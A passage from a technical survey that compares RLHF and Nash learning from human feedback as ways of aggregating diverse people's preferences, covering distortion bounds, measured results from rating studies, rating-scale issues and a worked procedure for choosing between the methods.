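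The synthetic ratings may also make groups look more distinct than they are. A model told that its persona is very technical may rate technical answers highly for that reason alone, while real engineers may want a short answer to a simple question. Each rating also comes from a separate request, so one respondent's ratings share only the persona, whereas real people have habits and dislikes that affect several of their ratings at once.

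### Noisy comparisons and the bound

Brodkey and colleagues also generated noisy comparisons from the same ratings. At β = 4, the mean worst-group distortions were as follows.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| NLHF | 1.27 | 1.32 |

With unlimited comparisons, GLHF's bound at this β is 2.07 for every group, which allows a loss of 107 percent. The measured losses of 9 and 6 percent are far below that. NLHF's bound covers only the population as a whole, so it can't be compared with NLHF's figures in this table.

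These results show that the two populations are far from the worst case, but they don't test the bound, which also has to hold for populations that nobody has sampled. The bound also doesn't account for sampling error. With about 3,000 comparisons, the version that includes this error gives no guarantee unless a group's best permitted lottery has an average utility of nearly 0.9.

Sampling error becomes more important as noise increases. The next table gives GLHF's worst-group distortion when it receives random pairs.

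| β | Bound with unlimited comparisons | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.125 | 1.530 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.105 | 1.103 |
| Infinite (no noise) | None | 1.091 | 1.099 |

As noise increases, the bound improves but the measured results get worse, because a few thousand very noisy labels are not enough to find the best lottery. At β = 0.5, the measured distortion can therefore exceed the bound without contradicting it. For a developer with limited labels, a low β is much less reassuring than the formula for D implies.

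### What the two studies can't settle

Choosing among four coffees or six fixed answers is much simpler than choosing among the texts a language model could produce, and neither study covers more than one prompt. The comparisons are also simulated from the ratings, so the studies don't test whether people's choices match their ratings or whether their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The worst-group figures depend on which groups the researchers chose. For the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues chose them by judgment, partly to include groups that disagree with the majority. They had also explored the data before setting people aside for this measurement. The second study used a fixed rule to select groups, but the rule also favored disagreement. Groups selected in these ways make a single policy look worse than randomly chosen groups would, and the confidence intervals don't account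 for this selection.

The main comparison also leaves out RLHF, the method most developers would want to see. RLHF might have done well, because Oko and colleagues proved their best guarantee for it when the compared responses and the reference lottery have the same distribution, and both were uniform in the NLHF setup.

In the coffee results, RLHF could have improved the population's average utility over NLHF's by at most about half a percent. NLHF's distortion was already 1.005, and no single permitted lottery can have a distortion below 1 for the whole population. RLHF could also have done worse, or treated the groups differently. Because the ratings and code are public, anyone could add RLHF by fitting one reward to the same comparisons and applying the same KL limit.

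### Whether one person's 4 equals another's

Averaging ratings assumes that the same number means the same utility for everyone and that each step on the scale adds the same utility. Brodkey and colleagues make both assumptions and set the utility of the lowest rating to zero. If the lowest-rated coffee is still much better than no coffee, their ratios overstate the proportional loss.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how differently people use a rating scale, based on the scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people in the PRISM data set gave to chatbot responses. The method adjusts a reward model's predictions for each person's usual score and for how widely their scores vary. When a person has supplied few ratings, it moves these adjustments toward the average. The method reduced the typical error in predicting withheld scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6 percent. Most of the improvement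 came from adjusting for people's usual scores.

Someone who rates everything 20 points higher than others do doesn't change which response has the highest average, but they do move the measured distortion ratio closer to 1. Someone who spreads their scores more widely has more influence on which response has the highest average.

A wide spread in a person's ratings can mean that they care more or only that they use more of the scale, and the ratings alone don't distinguish these cases. In the example of the 51 and the 49, y is the better choice if the minority cares more, but x is better if the minority only gives more extreme ratings.

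In Raj's results, age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained very little of how people used the scale. The only effect that survived correction for multiple tests was a link between gender and people's usual level, which accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between demographic groups, because differences in rating style may partly average out within them. Those differences still matter for a small group or one defined by its opinions.

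Ratings are also noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with gaps of up to 90 points, but because they searched for large gaps, these cases don't show how common such inconsistency is. Random errors mostly cancel in the average of a large test set, but in a small one they add to the chance variation that makes the benchmark lottery look better than it is.

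Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Labelers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. Five dollars is five times one dollar, but a rating of 5 need not mean five times the utility of a rating of 1.

Dollar amounts aren't directly comparable between people, because a dollar is usually worth more to someone with less money. In the earlier case of a chatbot that leaves out the Pell Grant, the students who most need the information could afford to pay the least for it. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeler's amounts. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also real differences in how much people have at stake. Comparability matters less for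 their own aim, which was to serve a single developer's preferences.

A developer can check whether the choice of rating scale matters by computing the distortion with raw ratings, with each person's average subtracted, and with each person's spread equalized. Subtracting averages leaves no meaningful zero, so the loss must then be measured as a difference rather than a ratio. If one method does best under every version, the developer doesn't need to decide which scale is right.

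### RLHF and NLHF trained side by side

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used both kinds of method to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of colors. With the five people from the earlier example, RLHF returned red almost every time, while a method designed to produce the maximal lottery returned blue. When they removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, the maximal-lottery method returned each color about a third of the time, and RLHF converged on green.

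The theory therefore predicts what a trained model does, at least when responses are single words. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues recorded which color each model returned, not how much anyone valued it, so the experiment can't show which method produced more utility.

Other comparisons use win rates, and the choice of opponent can determine which method looks better. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in the original NLHF experiments on summarizing text, an NLHF model had a win rate of 59.8 percent against an RLHF model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies and drew 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. It measured how often each method's choice beat a random movie, and RLHF did slightly better, at 77.8 percent compared with 77.1 percent for NLHF.

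RLHF had the higher win rate against a random option, and NLHF had the higher win rate against a rival policy, so each method did better on the measure closest to its own objective. Neither measure is average utility. The movie rankings come from MovieLens, which collects star ratings, so a study could use the same source to compare the two methods on ratings too.

Win rates can fail to show a gain in utility. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO on ordinary comparisons and another with a variant of DPO that uses the amounts people would pay. They then checked how often each model favored the response people preferred in pairs withheld from training.

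| Measure | DPO | Variant that uses amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair counts equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs count in proportion to the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |

The simple rate shows almost no difference, but the variant did about four points better when the important pairs counted for more. In a simulation, a reward model supplied the true utilities, so utility could be measured directly. The variant's gain in mean utility over the starting model was 50 percent higher than DPO's. These experiments compare two kinds of data rather than RLHF with NLHF, but a developer could score any two methods the same way.

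*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, a practical approximation to Nash learning. Three rounds of training raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for Mistral 7B. These rates are based on language-model judgments and corrected for response length. Each result comes from a single run in 2024.

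Tsai and colleagues also trained models with DPO, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Nash objective. The DPO models learned from an existing data set, while the Nash models learned from their own responses and from answers GPT-4o wrote. Removing GPT-4o's answers in a separate experiment lowered the win rate by at least 6 points. The practical Nash algorithm also uses DPO's loss function and differs mainly in how it builds the pairs. GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the final models, which could favor models trained on its ratings. Because one model supplied all the ratings, there was no disagreement between people to aggregate.

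*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies Nash methods when the model answers instead of during training. In a test on 100 prompts from a summarization data set, the expected win rate rose from 62.9 to 73.5 percent. A language model also judged these comparisons.

Such results can change with the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated a set of published models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All the preference-trained models scored below the model without preference training, although they had outscored it on two other benchmarks. Their ranking also differed substantially from the rankings in earlier reports that used an older judge. A gap of a few points between two training methods is therefore weak evidence about what users want, and even weaker evidence about how much utility they get.

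The choice of voting rule may matter less when the options differ clearly. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranks five versions of a Llama model, four of them trained on PRISM data. Borda and Copeland put all five in the same order. The ranking is again based on preferences and doesn't measure how much the models differ in utility.

To compare RLHF with NLHF on average utility, a developer needs many people to rate the same responses to each prompt. Data sets in which people rate only the responses in their own conversations don't provide this. The developer could train a model with each method on comparisons from some of the raters, using the same KL limit, and score both models on the other raters' ratings. Including a variety of prompts would matter more than adding many more raters to one prompt, because a few thousand tasters were enough to show a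 difference between the methods on four coffees, but not to show how often other choices resemble the choice among those coffees.

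## Deciding which standard should settle the choice of method

Existing measurements don't show whether RLHF or NLHF gives people more utility, but the theorems give NLHF a clearly better guarantee. So a developer has to decide how much weight to give that guarantee when data are scarce, and when new data should override it.

### Arguments for worst-case bounds

A worst-case bound doesn't require a prior over voters' utilities. Alipour and Goyal value distortion because its guarantees hold whatever those utilities are. Anyone who relies on a prior has to defend it, and comparisons alone can't show which prior is right.

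Defenders can add that the bound still holds when the user population changes, provided the developer collects new labels and retrains. The bound does not cover a model trained on the old population's labels. Suppose β is 2, 60 percent of annotators rate x at 1 and y at 0, and the rest do the reverse. NLHF chooses x and has a distortion of at most 1.31 for any population that supplies the labels. If the split among users later becomes 30 to 70, x gives them an average utility of 0.3, while y would give 0.7, so the old model's distortion is 2.33.

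Looking for the worst case also exposes design faults. Theorists found the mismatch between labeled responses and the reference model through the example in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially, and developers can often measure and correct that mismatch. Halpern and colleagues describe another fault: adding near-copies of a response can substantially change the rewards RLHF learns, as Procaccia and co-authors proved. Suppose A, B and C from the Chatbot Arena example are answers to a prompt instead of models, with the same win rates. B has the highest Borda score if annotators see all three equally often. If the model produces four paraphrases of B, A has the highest score, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

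Procaccia and co-authors correct this by giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbors, which requires a way to measure how similar two texts are. Exact copies do not affect the maximal lottery, but near-copies can. An average over test prompts would include the loss from such faults but would not show what caused it.

Halpern and colleagues also argue that training magnifies small errors in aggregation. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, but an error makes the worse one's reward 0.1 higher. The trained model then gives the worse response 73 percent of the time with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, and 99 percent of the time with a penalty of 0.02. This is a good reason to worry about rare errors in the reward, but it supports only part of the worst-case approach. A distortion bound covers all populations, while training searches only over responses and doesn't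 make users' preferences any more unusual. The argument mainly supports testing the trained model on its own responses instead of the ones annotators labeled.

### Arguments against them

The population behind a worst-case bound may never occur, because real preferences often have a structure that rules it out, as Ebadian and colleagues note. In the coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues, NLHF lost only about half a percent of the achievable average utility, even without a guarantee.

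Dai and Fleisig think the worst case suits elections better than preference training. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and ballots tend to cover all of them, which limits the utilities voters could have. Annotators, by contrast, see only a tiny sample of an endless set of texts. Dai and Fleisig suggest a narrower worst case that varies how much each feature of a text matters to people, while staying consistent with the labels. For example, someone may prefer both longer answers and answers free of gender stereotypes, but care far more about avoiding stereotypes.

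One reply is that rare cases occur often when a model is widely used. With a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million case occurs a thousand times daily. But on a utility scale from 0 to 1, such cases can lower the average by at most one millionth, so the reply matters only to someone who cares about individual failures as well as the average.

Critics also object that the distortion ratio can be large even when the loss in average utility is tiny, as in the population where NLHF's distortion is 2.34 but the loss is 0.013. Developers can meet this objection by bounding the loss instead of the ratio. For NLHF at the same β of 4.595, the loss is at most 0.197.

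Judging rules by worst-case distortion can also lead to unappealing choices, such as plurality when people's rankings contain no errors. Gölz and colleagues, and Alipour and Goyal, reply that plurality is no longer recommended when people's choices are noisy, which is true if their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The objection with the most practical weight concerns generalization. Gölz and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time and set aside the problem of predicting preferences on one prompt from labels on others. Halpern and colleagues point out that a real system has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and new people. The linearization lemma shows how much prediction errors could matter. If the preference model's win rates are wrong by at most e, NLHF's average utility is at least

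U(x*)/D − e/T,

where U(x*) is the average utility of the best response and T is the slope of the tangent, β/4. At β = 4.595, an error of five percentage points weakens the guarantee from 2.34 to 2.9 if the best response has an average utility of 0.5. If the best response averages only 0.1, the guarantee disappears. RLHF might generalize better, because a reward model has to learn one number per response while a preference model has to learn one per pair, but the distortion theorems don't address this.

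An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that universal guarantees can be both too pessimistic and too optimistic. They can rule out methods that work well on realistic data, and they can fail badly when the data change or people adapt their behavior to the system.

### What measured averages show and miss

A measured average shows how a method performs for actual users on actual prompts, including the errors from generalization, too few labels and imperfect training that the bounds leave out. Xiao and colleagues give a related reason to look at typical data, which is that RLHF violates many standard requirements for voting rules but meets some of them on data they consider common in practice.

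A test result depends on the raters, prompts and rating scale used. If 300 randomly chosen prompts produce no serious failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 1 percent. An average can also hide large losses to a minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average loss of 0.02 could mean that everyone loses 0.02, or that 2 percent of people lose everything and the rest lose nothing.

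Reporting results by group helps only for groups someone thought to examine. An and Du describe a similar difficulty with neural networks that run auctions. Researchers test these networks by searching for false bids that would benefit a bidder. A weak search underestimates the gain from lying, so an auction can look sound during training and fail when someone searches harder. Similarly, a quick search that finds no badly served groups is only weak evidence that none exist.

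### What to guarantee and what to average

People who disagree about worst cases may have different ones in mind. A worst case can cover:

- **Utilities:** all the utilities that fit the labels already collected.
- **Populations:** all populations, including those that would have produced different labels. The bound D is of this kind.
- **Groups:** every group of users that the developer has named.
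- **Prompts:** every prompt, however rare.

A developer can want a guarantee over some things, such as groups, and an average over others, such as prompts. Consider two groups and two equally common prompts. Policy A gives the first group utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 on the two prompts, and the second group 0.3 and 0.9. Policy B gives both groups 0.5 on both prompts. Averaged over prompts, each group gets 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, so A is better for both. But on each prompt, A gives one of the groups only 0.3, so a developer who wants a guarantee for each group on each prompt should choose B.

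Averaging over prompts makes sense for a writing assistant that the same people use every day, because good and bad answers offset each other. It makes less sense for urgent medical questions, which a person may ask only once.

The form of a group guarantee matters too. A method called Group Robust Preference Optimization minimizes the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group below that maximum can still do much worse than it could have done. They therefore compare each group's result with the result it would get under its own best policy. Latham and Moharrami instead set a minimum average utility for each protected group. A minimum suits a developer who knows what level of service is acceptable. Comparing a group's result with its best possible result doesn't require that knowledge, but the two can be close even when the best policy serves the group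 badly.

### Whether average utility is the right goal

Both standards usually take average utility as the goal. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. Halpern and colleagues discuss Nash welfare, a goal that uses the geometric mean and favors broad approval.

Changing the goal can reverse which of two methods is better. In population B of the five people and their colors, blue has an average utility of 0.60 and red has 0.14, so Borda does badly by choosing red. But two people get nothing from blue, so its Nash welfare is zero, and red is the better choice by that standard. Blue would be better again if those two people rated it 0.01 instead of 0, because the geometric mean of the five utilities would then be 0.16 for blue and 0.13 for red. Someone who prefers Nash welfare therefore needs especially good evidence about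 who gets almost nothing.

### Three rules under each standard

The next table compares plurality with the two main training methods. Its worst-case rows show distortion, and "possible gain" is the gap in average utility between a random response and the best one.

| Standard | Plurality | Borda or RLHF | Maximal lottery or NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, error-free rankings, unit-sum utilities | Order m² | Infinite | Infinite |
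| Worst case, Bradley–Terry choices with β = 4.595, no KL limit | At least 48 with 100 responses | At most 4.69 | 2.34 |
| Worst case, Bradley–Terry choices with a KL limit | No result | Can grow exponentially with β; order β with clipped rewards and matching distributions | At most 2.34 at β = 4.595 |
| Share of possible gain, 100 independent people, 10 responses | 52% | 95% | No figure |
| Share of possible gain, blocs of 60 and 40 people, 10 responses | 78% | 96% | 78% |
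| Measured distortion, four coffees, everyone together | Not measured | Not measured | 1.005 |
| Measured distortion, four coffees, worst-off group | Not measured | Not measured | 1.28 |

Each rule leads in at least one row. NLHF has the best guarantees for noisy comparisons, and Borda has the best expected results when everyone has the same amount at stake. The measured rows would be most useful to a developer, but they cover only one of the three rules.

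### A precedent from the analysis of algorithms

Computer scientists faced a similar conflict over the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It was fast in practice, but Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that it can take exponentially many steps. In 2001, Spielman and Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the input and the analyst adds small random changes, then calculates the expected running time. For a version of the simplex method, this time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so its slow cases depend on finely tuned inputs.

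Alipour and Goyal describe their work on noisy voters as a smoothed analysis of distortion. An adversary chooses everyone's utilities, and random noise then changes how each voter perceives their own utilities before ranking the alternatives. Alipour and Goyal measure distortion with the original utilities, whereas smoothed analysis normally uses the altered ones. In a large electorate the noise averages out, so both sets of utilities usually give almost the same distortion.

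Developers can borrow the idea by checking whether a bad example still holds after small changes. RLHF's exponential example doesn't, because at β = 10 almost all of the loss disappears once the reference model gives the best response one time in 10,000. The example of 51 people who slightly prefer x and 49 who strongly prefer y is much more robust. If people choose without error, every utility can change by up to 0.04 and the majority will still pick x, with a distortion above 2.2. This second example deserves more concern when β is high, and switching from RLHF to NLHF doesn't help with it.

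### A procedure for choosing

A bound can show that a method is unsafe under certain conditions, but its size is a poor guide to the loss on a typical prompt. It therefore makes sense to rule out methods using bounds and choose among the rest using measurements. Before doing either, the developer should settle the goal and decide which groups or prompts need a guarantee.

1. **Reject methods with unlimited loss.** Reject a method if its loss has no limit under conditions the pipeline meets and another candidate avoids that failure. If possible, remove the condition instead, for example by collecting better pairs. All the bounds rise without limit as β grows, so a high β alone doesn't favor either RLHF or NLHF.
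2. **Rank the rest by measured loss.** Use ratings from people who supplied no training labels, and compare models at the same distance from the reference model. If the difference is within sampling error, the better bound can break the tie.
3. **Inspect the worst groups and prompts.** Read the responses as well as the scores, and confirm any large gap with new ratings, since a search through many groups will find some gaps by chance.
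4. **Report β, the mismatch and the benchmark.** Give a range for β, say which model wrote the labeled responses, and state what policy the loss is relative to and what a utility of zero means. It also helps to report worst-case distortion next to distortion on the actual ratings, as Ge and colleagues did for movies and opinions on abortion.

### A general assistant with fresh labels

Suppose a company updating a general assistant draws pairs of responses independently from the current model, keeps every individual label, and estimates from test questions that β is between 3 and 5. The company has no reason to reject either NLHF or RLHF with clipped rewards. For β in this range, NLHF's distortion is at most 2.53, and RLHF with clipped rewards has a guarantee of order β because the labeled responses match the reference model.

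New raters then score both trained models on 500 prompts. RLHF achieves an average utility of 0.71 and NLHF achieves 0.69. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is 0.01 to 0.03. The company should choose RLHF, even though NLHF has the better bound.

In the breakdown by group, users over 65 get an average utility of 0.52 from RLHF and 0.61 from NLHF on questions about medication. These questions make up 2 percent of use, so the difference changes the overall average by only about 0.002, but a bad answer about medication could do serious harm. If new ratings confirm the gap, the company can use the NLHF model for those questions and the RLHF model for everything else.

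### Old labels and a divided public

Now suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers questions about a disputed housing policy. Its labels are four years old, and annotators mostly compared each version's answers with those of the version before. RLHF can have unlimited distortion when pairs are chosen this way, and reweighting can't make up for comparisons that are mostly missing, so the city should reject RLHF on these data. NLHF keeps its bound in theory, but only for the people who labeled the data four years ago and only if the city knows the win rates accurately. If the city can't collect new data, NLHF is the safer choice, and the city should keep the model close to a reference model whose answers it has checked.

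Collecting new labels could change the decision. Suppose the current model gives four kinds of answer equally often, and new ratings show these utilities:

| Answer | Homeowners (60%) | Renters (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors homeowners | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Evasive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Favors renters | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

The city draws new pairs independently, β is 10, and the KL limit is loose enough to allow any of the four answers. NLHF returns the answer that favors homeowners because it beats the compromise in 53 percent of comparisons and also beats the other two. RLHF returns the compromise because it has the highest Borda score. RLHF's worst-case distortion bound is 10 and NLHF's is 5, but RLHF gives residents a higher average utility and gives renters a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.1. With the new labels, the city should switch to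 RLHF.

The result depends on how often annotators see the evasive answer, because the compromise gets much of its Borda score from beating that answer. If evasive answers made up less than about 5 percent of the labeled responses and the other three stayed equally common, RLHF would also choose the answer that favors homeowners. The city should therefore publish how often each kind of answer appeared among the labeled responses. Giving each group its favorite would raise the average to 0.84, but a city may have good reason to give all residents the same answer about its own policy.
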